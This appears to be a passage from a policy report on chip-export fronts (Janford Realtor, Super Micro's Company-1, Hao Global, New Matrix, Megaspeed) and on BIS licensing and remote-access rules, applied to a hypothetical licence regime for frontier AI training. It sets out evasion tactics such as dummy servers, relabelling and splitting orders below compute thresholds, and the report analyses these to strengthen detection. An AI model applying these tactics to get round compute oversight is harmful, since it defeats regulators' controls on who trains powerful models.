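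P could not do most of this work, because it has no right to A's bank statements or private agreements. NHIS is in a similar position in Korea, even though it pays the bills. The FCC had an easier job because applicants had to hand over their agreements to claim the discount. An AI regulator could likewise require every funding and side agreement with the licence application, and treat concealing one as grounds for cancelling the licence. It probably could not publish the agreements, because AI developers would want their terms kept secret, so it would not have the help that the FCC got from rival bidders.

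The regulator would also have to ask early. The FCC took more than six months after the auction to reach its first decision, and Korean police take almost a year to investigate a hospital, while D's run would be over in 90 days. The FCC could wait because it had not yet granted the discount and only had to refuse it. NHIS has to try to recover money it has already paid out. A regulator that discovered D after the run would be worse off still, since D could have copied the weights anywhere and P could not take back the computing. P should therefore not release the chips until the regulator has seen who is paying and who will receive the model.

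The regulator could also take a large deposit from A before the run and keep it if A turned out to be fronting for someone else. Otherwise there may be little left to collect, as NHIS found. The deposit would have to be well above the $10 million D is offering, because A would take into account the chance of not being caught. If A expected a one-in-ten chance of losing the deposit, any deposit under $100 million would leave the deal profitable on average, unless losing the licence would cost A enough to make up the difference.

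## Front companies and licensed buyers in the trade in Nvidia chips

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and smugglers have obtained them through unlicensed companies that claimed to be buying for themselves or for another permitted customer. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to license some sales to China. New York Times reporters found empty offices at the addresses of two of the approved Chinese companies.

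### A property company in Tampa

Janford Realtor, of Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips for China. They also charged Jing Chen and Brian Raymond, whose electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied chips to the group. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the indictment, Ho, Chen and Li found the Chinese customers first and then placed orders through Janford and another American company.

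The indictment describes four exports through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two took 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200 chips and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The H100 succeeded the A100, and the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China, drew up fake contracts and never applied for a licence.

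A property company has no obvious use for a supercomputer. According to Fox 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, Ho tried in May 2025 to rename the firm "Janford AI Solutions Realty", which would have made the mismatch slightly less noticeable. If the allegations are true, Raymond already knew where the chips were going and had no reason to ask why the firm wanted them. Only the companies that supplied Raymond could have asked who his customers were.

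Police arrested all four in November 2025 on charges that include conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering. Raymond did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. Corvex, a company he had advised, said it had no part in the alleged scheme and had withdrawn a job offer to him.

### A buyer in Southeast Asia

The largest case involves alleged accomplices inside the seller, an American server manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* does not name the manufacturer, but most observers take it to be Super Micro Computer, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

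Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, known in the indictment as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, while the manufacturer's compliance staff received false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

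When the manufacturer audited Company-1 in August 2025, the defendants had allegedly prepared thousands of dummy servers, which looked right but did not work. Surveillance cameras later recorded Sun and another broker moving serial-number labels onto some of the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection.

Counting boxes and reading serial numbers is therefore a weak inspection. An inspector who asked to see a random sample running would probably have exposed the replicas. Better still, the manufacturer could have asked before the sale where the servers would run. At an assumed price of $300,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers. If each draws 10 kilowatts, they need 83 megawatts in total, not counting cooling. A company that meant to use them would have a data centre of that size, or a contract with one, and an electricity supplier who could confirm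 it.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro told CNN that it has a robust compliance programme and is cooperating with the investigation.

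### What Lenovo heard from its customer

Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas-based investigation, shows how an apparently honest seller can fail to spot a front. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the H100 and H200 chips that Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at at least $160 million. The Wire China, which read the court papers, describes Hao Global as a shell company supplied by the computer maker Lenovo.

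In October 2024, Hsu placed his first order, buying 60 baseboards (circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips) for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's American compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. The boards travelled there through New York, Singapore and Hong Kong.

The second order was 300 baseboards for a total of $55.6 million, and this time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. On 15 January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global sent Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo exactly that amount as a deposit. Hsu's bank could have noticed that the two payments matched, but Lenovo saw only a payment from its own customer. BIS agents detained the first part of the order in Atlanta that February.

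The smugglers then allegedly began using warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and declared the goods as adapters. In May 2025 someone told the authorities about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse. Agents quietly removed the chips, and the group assumed thieves had taken them. A person linked to Fortune Global offered a $1 million ransom to an undercover agent. Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, then organised a team to inspect the goods, prosecutors say, and investigators learned more about who wanted the chips from the people who came to check on them than from the invoices.

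Fortune Global also shows how little a shareholder register may reveal. Its register lists one man as the sole owner. The Wire China found that Fortune Global's website was registered with an email address from Shengda, a mainland logistics company, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. Shengda did not respond to The Wire China's request for comment.

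Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips reached China, according to Covering Katy. Hsu was due for sentencing in February 2026. Prosecutors accuse Yuan and Fanyue Gong of running the relabelling. Both pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston in early 2026.

Lenovo said this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity and paperwork, and there is no sign in the court papers that Lenovo took part. Nvidia said it mainly sells to well-known partners who work with it to follow the export rules. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have looked harder at its customer. Lenovo could at least have phoned the Thai company, using a number it had found itself, to ask whether it was expecting $55.6 million of equipment.

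In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company over another $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven people charged in four cases by the end of November, with two guilty pleas. Those numbers fit the four cases described here if the two pleas are Hsu's and Sun's, which would mean that no Janford defendant had pleaded guilty. The $974 million appears to be the sum of prosecutors' main figures, including chips that agents stopped but only $510 million of Company-1's purchases.

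### What BIS asks about buyers of H200s

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse such sales. The bureau now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

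The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The rule also limits memory bandwidth, and the total TPP of a product that exporters send to China may not exceed half the total they have shipped to customers in the United States.

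Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, which are supposed to keep military users and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely. If the buyer will rent out computing, the exporter must also list the intended remote users who are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The list is needed because a developer can rent chips instead of importing them, from a company such as Megaspeed (see the next section).

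A buyer that rents out computing must also promise not to give any user not disclosed in the licence the weights of a model trained on the chips, unless BIS agrees. A frontier AI licence would need much the same condition to cover E, the client in the earlier example who pays Company A to train a model.

Before export, an independent American laboratory with no stake in any party to the sale must test a sample from each shipment, but it tests only whether the chips perform as the exporter described. No independent body has to check the buyer in the same way. Much of what BIS learns about the buyer comes from the buyer itself, through an exporter that wants to make the sale, so a front company would write its own account of how it keeps out the party it fronts for.

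BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of exporters' certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. The rule does not require a visit to the buyer, even though BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year.

### New Matrix and Maginfra

New Matrix, one of the companies that BIS approved, was to assemble H200s into AI servers. When the New York Times looked for it in November 2026, its listed address in a Beijing industrial park was a bare shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list it, and neither a receptionist nor a manager at the park's management office had any record of it. The Times' report, carried in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), says the company was 17 months old and had left few traces online.

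Chinese corporate records also linked New Matrix's owners to a private equity fund that the US government put on a trade blacklist in 2024. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) names the fund as Wise Road and says that two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to it. Two analysts told the New York Times that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with the fund. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

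In September the Times had reported that another approved company, Maginfra, had an apparently unused office. Analysts connect Maginfra with the blacklisted server maker Inspur. Neither New Matrix nor Maginfra replied to CNBC's request for comment, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

A BIS spokesman told the Times that the agency carefully reviews every application for national security risks. He said it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Nvidia replied that it made no sense for China's military to depend on American technology, and that China had strictly limited H200 imports. Neither BIS nor Nvidia explained in its reply who runs New Matrix. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that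 Commerce or Nvidia was checking enough to ensure that buyers kept to the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

New Matrix should have had to explain itself before it got an approval, because it had no known premises, hardly any history and owners linked to a blacklisted fund. In GAO's 2016 test, two regulators refused invented companies a radioactive-material licence for lesser reasons. The empty office does not prove that New Matrix is a front, since reporters visited months after the approval and the company could have been waiting for chips, few of which had arrived in China, before fitting it out. The reported ties to Wise Road rest on people who appear in several companies' records, which is weaker evidence than proof that Wise Road owns or directs New Matrix.

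### The House committee's licence records

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published details of chip export applications, which the law normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) says some applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts". Between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips in 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Exporters had asked for 3,444,160.

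The committee's summary mentions public concern about three companies that appeared in several of Nvidia's applications: New Matrix, Maginfra and Aivres Systems. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called New Matrix and Maginfra "fake companies". He said "if" when discussing whether BIS had approved sales to them, but the Times had reported that BIS cleared both.

The best-known Chinese technology companies received most of the approvals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. ByteDance and Tencent were also each to get 75,000 AMD chips through wholly owned subsidiaries. The repeated figure suggests a ceiling for each buyer, perhaps applied separately to each supplier. If BIS did set one, the use of subsidiaries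 shows why a regulator needs to say whether a limit applies to a single company or to its whole group.

The records are dated 11 May 2026 and mark the sales "Approved, not shipped". In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been very few. Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China, although sales there of H200s and related chips had brought in $2.4 billion in a single quarter. So some chips arrived, but the records do not show how many or who received them, including whether New Matrix received any.

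Nvidia said its approvals were for limited volumes under strict conditions, and that its shipments were legal and authorised by BIS. AMD said it complies with US export law. Commerce pointed to the January rule and said several agencies consult on each decision. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD did not immediately reply to Reuters.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's leading Democrat, said that BIS seemed to have approved licences "with little scrutiny". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, disagreed because BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested. But this mainly shows that BIS limited the quantity, which does not help to establish who is behind New Matrix. In one application Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, which is undoubtedly a real company, and BIS allowed only 75,000.

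The committee also said that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. The same rating seems unlikely to suit both Baidu, a famous company with large data centres, and New Matrix. Because the rating never varies, it doesn't help officials decide which applicants to visit.

### Warning signs before the sale

Several warning signs were visible before anything changed hands, although not always to the seller.

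| Warning sign | Example | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The purchase does not fit the business | Janford Realtor and supercomputers | Any seller who read the name |
| The company has little business of its own | Hao Global's first order, for $10.8 million | Lenovo, by asking for accounts or customers |
| The stated user differs from one order to the next | Hao Global named an American user, then a Thai one | Lenovo |
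| Another company supplies the money | Fortune Global's $1.5 million, passed on in two days | Hsu's bank |
| The buyer has nowhere to run the machines | Company-1's $2.5 billion of servers, supposedly in storage | The manufacturer, by asking about power and data centres |
| The company is new | New Matrix, created around June 2025 | Nvidia and BIS, from Chinese company records |
| Nobody is at the address | New Matrix and Maginfra | Anyone who visited |
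| The owners have links to a blacklisted firm | New Matrix and Wise Road | Nvidia and BIS, from Chinese company records |

Most of these signs also occur in honest companies. Every company starts out new, resellers often name a different user for each order, and a young developer may well spend an investor's money soon after receiving it. The most useful checks are on things a genuine buyer can easily explain, such as where it will plug in the machines. A front can forge a power contract, but the seller can check it with the electricity company.

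The seller also needs someone who can refuse the order. In the Super Micro case, the compliance staff allegedly faced opposition from a co-founder of their company, who stood to gain from the sales. A cloud provider would have the same problem if its sales director wanted an order that its compliance staff distrusted. A regulator could help by requiring the provider to send it the compliance staff's findings directly.

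### When the regulator has approved the front

Lenovo might have stopped Hao Global by asking better questions. It needed no official's permission to refuse the order, and Hsu had no official document to overcome its doubts. But if a seller looking into New Matrix had asked BIS whether the approval was real, BIS would have confirmed it.

Provider P would face the same problem if Company A were a licensed shell that the barred developer D had set up. P might notice that A was less than a year old and had no staff at its address, but to refuse the $260 million order, it would have to trust its own judgement over the regulator's. If anyone later complained, P could answer, as Nvidia did, that the government had authorised the sale.

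Only the regulator can correct such a mistake, for example by requiring a visit before each licence is first used. BIS would have had time for these visits, because the records still listed the approved chips as not shipped on 11 May, and few had left by July. People familiar with the approvals told the Times that BIS had cleared only about two dozen Chinese companies to buy or handle H200s, so a small team could have visited them all.

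American officials would probably have needed the Chinese government's consent to inspect companies in Beijing. A national regulator that licensed developers at home could give itself the power to enter their premises, but an international one would need its member states to agree in advance that its inspectors may visit any applicant, because a government backing a front company would have good reason to refuse.

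## Megaspeed and the US rule on renting computing power abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country without breaking American law. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with its main data centres in Malaysia, grew enormously by supplying that market. American officials have investigated whether some of its chips also went to China, which would have been illegal without a licence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals and requires data centres to find out who owns their customers.

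### From 7Road to Megaspeed

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* (SEA stands for Southeast Asia). AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) gives the later history from company filings. The firm began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its sole owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. The same two Singaporeans are the only listed officers of both companies, and Swiftdata shares an address with one of them, the company secretary. AsiaOne names no beneficial owner.

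Accounts also differ on when Alice Huang, the former managing director, left. Press reports say November 2023, while Megaspeed says August 2025. Most of the company's known orders fall between those dates, so her departure date matters for establishing who ran it at the time.

Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Its revenue rose from zero to $294 million, and it lost $20 million. Thairath Online, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, says the company imported Nvidia equipment worth many thousands of times the cash it held and did not explain where the money came from.

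### What the internal records show

Reuters later reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which suggest part of an answer. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries the main report (the title gives the total in Singapore dollars). The approvals add up to US$13.3 billion, which is not the value of the chips Megaspeed bought because the total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026).

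Megaspeed's most prominent customer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded a $2.12 billion refundable deposit from Apex for 615 computing modules, or about $3.4 million each. That July, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an $804 million order for 249 modules with Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about $3.2 million each. If the modules were similar, Apex's deposit roughly covered their price, and Apex was in effect financing the company it rented from. The deposit came too late to explain how Megaspeed's assets reached $3 billion in 2024.

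Speedmatrix also recorded the purchase of 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and a separate agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules. Megaspeed may well have bought those servers specifically for Apex, although the matching numbers do not prove it.

Aivres Systems, the Californian company that appeared in several of the Nvidia licence applications published by the House committee, supplied Speedmatrix's largest orders. Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, which the US blacklisted in 2023. The orders include 3,450 servers with H100s and 3,066 with H200s, for about $1.6 billion in total. Each server cost roughly $244,000, so each probably held eight chips, for a total of about 52,000.

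At 10 kilowatts each, these servers would need about 65 megawatts before cooling. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an agreement for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia over seven years, and it had several smaller leases there. Unlike a buyer with only a warehouse, it had at least arranged somewhere to run a large number of servers, though the leases do not prove that the servers arrived. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. Some servers may have arrived before there was room for them.

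Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers fulfilled, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the export licences that some sales may have needed. The records do not show hardware reaching China. They also do not disclose who ultimately used the computing power that Apex paid for. Alibaba develops its own AI models and also sells cloud services, so even a landlord who knew that Apex was Alibaba could not assume that Alibaba was doing the training. (A later section covers resold accounts.)

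### Lawful rental and alleged diversion

BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that American export controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries they could not have sent the chips to.

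From 2023, American rules also covered chips sold outside China to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. It could therefore be lawful for Alibaba to rent a computer in Malaysia that a supplier would need a licence to sell to it.

| Conduct | American rules before 19 November 2026 | What is known about Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents chips in another country | Generally allowed | Megaspeed recorded large rental agreements with Apex |
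| A supplier sells chips abroad to a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent | Licence needed | American investigators have examined who owns Megaspeed |
| Someone moves the chips to China | Licence needed | Investigators suspect this. Megaspeed denies it |

The deposits make it harder to tell renting from buying. If Apex paid the full price of particular machines in advance, an investigator could reasonably ask whether Megaspeed had bought them on Apex's behalf. But a customer may also pay a large deposit because its supplier has no money and the chips are scarce. The contract terms would help decide between these explanations, especially whether Apex could take the machines away and who would bear the loss if they broke.

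The legality of past rentals is now disputed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS's new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators who relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 would have a strong complaint if BIS punished them now for those rentals.

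### Investigations and replies

The Commerce Department's investigation became public in October 2025, when the New York Times reported that officials were examining whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get round export controls. *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to more than six current and former officials and other people familiar with the companies. The same month, Singapore's police said they were investigating "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", and a year later the home affairs ministry said the investigation was continuing. Malaysia said only that it was monitoring compliance.

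Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It does act against fraud and dishonesty, so a false statement by a company in Singapore might be a crime there even if the rental or export it concealed was not. Breaching an international AI licence would likewise not be an offence in the countries hosting the data centres unless they had agreed to make it one.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Exporters need a licence to supply a listed company with goods that US rules cover. The US also blacklisted Apex that day, citing concern that advanced equipment might go to unauthorised users, which is a lower standard than proof of diversion.

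Alibaba disputes the listing and says that Apex has never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including export controls. It also says it cooperated with American inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance. A thorough census could show whether chips are missing if the inspectors test the machines as well as count them, but it could not by itself show who had been using the chips.

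Nvidia says its policy is to comply with export controls and that it is cooperating with congressional investigations. It has also answered Washington's request for documents about Megaspeed. Nvidia was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it, though by then Speedmatrix had recorded more than $2 billion of orders with Aivres.

The blacklisting quickly affected at least one supplier that does not sell chips. DayOne, a data-centre company, is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). A landlord can evidently act within days once a government has named the tenant, but knowing which tenants to worry about before then is much harder.

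### A Malaysian company with three local directors

Anyone could discover that Apex belonged to Alibaba. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Chinese AI developer that had done more to hide its role. The developer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, at first through a subsidiary in Singapore. After Nvidia and its suppliers began to look more closely at who was using the chips, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

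Four engineers flew from Beijing with hard drives of training data in their suitcases, and the developer later took the resulting model back to China. No chips had to enter the country. The Journal did not name the developer. The rental was probably lawful under the Commerce Department's long-standing position.

But the case is a bad sign for any scheme that relies on providers to identify who is presenting a licence, because the provider itself suggested the disguise. A supplier checking the new company would have found a local address, local directors and a parent that was not obviously Chinese. The data centre knew the developer was behind the new company because it had dealt with the developer under another name. A simple question to ask a provider is therefore whether the same customer, machines or engineers previously appeared under a different company.

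### What section 744.24 requires

BIS released its new rule on remote access in mid-November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", which means it took effect at once but BIS is still taking comments, until 19 January 2027. The part on rental abroad is section 744.24 of the export regulations.

Under this section, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, which here includes Hong Kong. "Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000.

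- **Knowledge.** American export law defines this broadly. It includes being aware of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. An exporter cannot protect itself by refusing to ask. But if it asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies, it may not have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.
- **Ultimate parent.** A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese, so Apex's address does not help it. This wording differs from the 50 percent ownership test that a later section explains.
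- **Linked data centres.** The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as ones that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **Changes of use.** Chips can become subject to the rule after delivery. If a Malaysian data centre buys them for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, that change can itself need a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export.
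- **Existing services.** A data centre that already provided this much computing to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), directs data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and look for anyone in the countries concerned who owns or controls those customers, even through other companies. This goes further than checking a customer's address or immediate shareholder.

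The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption will be difficult to check. Alibaba, for example, runs online shops and also trains advanced general-purpose models, and both activities can use the same chips. A provider that cannot read its customer's code would largely have to rely on the customer to say which activity it was hosting.

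The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, but the worldwide control on renting to Chinese companies still applies to them. Some shipments that were already on their way have 30 days' grace.

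### How much computing the threshold allows

The H100 and H200 each have a TPP of about 15,840, so the threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to roughly 760 chips. A customer could rent 94 eight-chip servers and stay below it, but a 95th would take the total slightly over. Megaspeed's recorded orders for H100 and H200 servers come to about 69 times the threshold.

An H100's peak speed is 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, but chips never keep that up throughout a training run, so suppose that these achieve 40 percent of it. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, and the total is:

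760 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

A run of 10^26 operations, the size of Company A's licence in the earlier example, is about 43 times larger and would take ten and a half years on 760 chips. The threshold therefore makes exporters and data centres check who owns a customer long before the customer has access to enough chips to finish such a run in a reasonable time. This partly solves the problem with category 3 radioactive sources, where nobody added up purchases that were individually too small to attract attention.

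The amount allowed is still useful to a developer. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. If H100s needed the same number of chip-hours, 760 of them could do that work in about five months.

Section 744.24 also limits how fast a customer can compute, whereas an AI licence would limit the total amount of computation. A developer with 760 H100s would pass ControlAI's proposed licensing threshold of 10^25 operations after about 385 days without exceeding the export threshold. To catch this, a regulator would need the provider to keep a running total for each customer, which providers can do from their billing records.

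### Splitting the order

Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants 1,500 H100s at one Malaysian data centre. It registers two companies, and each rents 750 chips, or about 11.9 million TPP.

If both companies have an obvious Chinese parent, this should achieve nothing. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing that a data centre provides to "companies" of the relevant kind, which suggests that the data centre has to add up what it provides to all of them, even if they are unrelated. Wiley Rein's alert refers to "an entity", which could mean that each customer has a separate allowance. BIS needs to settle which reading is correct, because under the second a data centre full of Chinese customers could stay outside the rule as long as none of them rented a very large amount of computing power.

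Now suppose that one of the two companies has Malaysian directors and an offshore parent, like the one in the Wall Street Journal's report. The data centre counts only 11.9 million TPP for Chinese customers and concludes that it needs no licence. Someone checking the papers would probably miss the mistake unless they identified the offshore parent's beneficial owner.

The data centre might be able to tell from how the chips are used that one developer is behind both accounts. To train one model on all 1,500 chips, the developer has to move enormous amounts of data between the two halves during the run. The data centre would normally have to connect them through its fastest internal network, and it should be suspicious if two supposedly unrelated customers ask for this. If the developer trained a separate model on each half, there would be no such traffic. The data centre could also notice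 that the same engineers log in to both accounts or that the same bank account pays both bills.

Splitting the order between two data centres with different operators is harder to detect, because each operator sees 750 chips and has no reason to know about the other. The sites are not obviously "linked" if their operators have not connected them. The developer could move an unfinished model from one site to the other. It could also run both sites at once and exchange updates over the internet, though this is slower and more difficult. In that case, BIS would have to decide whether a connection made only by the customer turns two sites into linked data centres.

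A very large run would be difficult to hide this way. To reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 43 sites just below the threshold, or 79 if it needed the 60,000 chips that Heim and colleagues estimate. Coordinating that many sites would be expensive, and somebody would probably reveal the scheme. A run of 10^25 operations would need only five sites, which is much more plausible.

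BIS could notice some of this. Most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and the four other countries now need a BIS licence, so it can see roughly where the chips are. It could also ask operators for lists of their larger customers, including those below the threshold, but someone would then have to compare the lists by beneficial owner.

### Arguments over controlling rental

BIS's case for the rule is that restrictions on shipping chips lose much of their purpose if the same companies can use the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the change as bringing protections for remote access closer to those for physical exports. The argument is persuasive for training, because once the developer in the Malaysian case had its model, it made little difference that the chips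 had stayed in Malaysia.

The best argument against restricting rental is that a rented chip stays under the provider's control. The provider can cut off a customer, whereas BIS has little hope of recovering a chip once it is in China. Making rental harder may push Chinese developers towards smugglers or Huawei chips, and American companies would lose sales in either case. Supervised rental would keep some of that business and let the United States stop the rentals later.

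Supervision only works if the provider knows who its customers are and wants to tell the regulator. The Malaysian data centre apparently did not want to know its customers or report them. Section 744.24 does not ban rental, so BIS could still license customers whose ownership and purpose it understands. How often BIS intends to approve these licences will determine whether the rule makes rental more visible to regulators or more hidden.

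Industry also has practical complaints. Morrison Foerster expects major implications for many businesses and lists the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comment. At the prices Megaspeed recorded, 95 H100 servers cost about $23 million, which a large Chinese bank or carmaker might spend without planning to build a frontier model. An operator serving such a customer has 90 days to obtain a licence, under definitions that even specialist lawyers find unclear.

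BIS officials will have to interpret the rule when exporters ask what counts as a linked data centre or an ultimate parent, even though BIS's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

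Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face consequences such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls. That threat may persuade a government to inspect its data centres, but may also discourage it from reporting what it finds. An international licensing scheme would do better to reward countries that report a disguised customer, for instance by letting their data centres keep buying chips during the investigation.

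## Huawei chips ordered through Sophgo, and the parallel with subcontracted training

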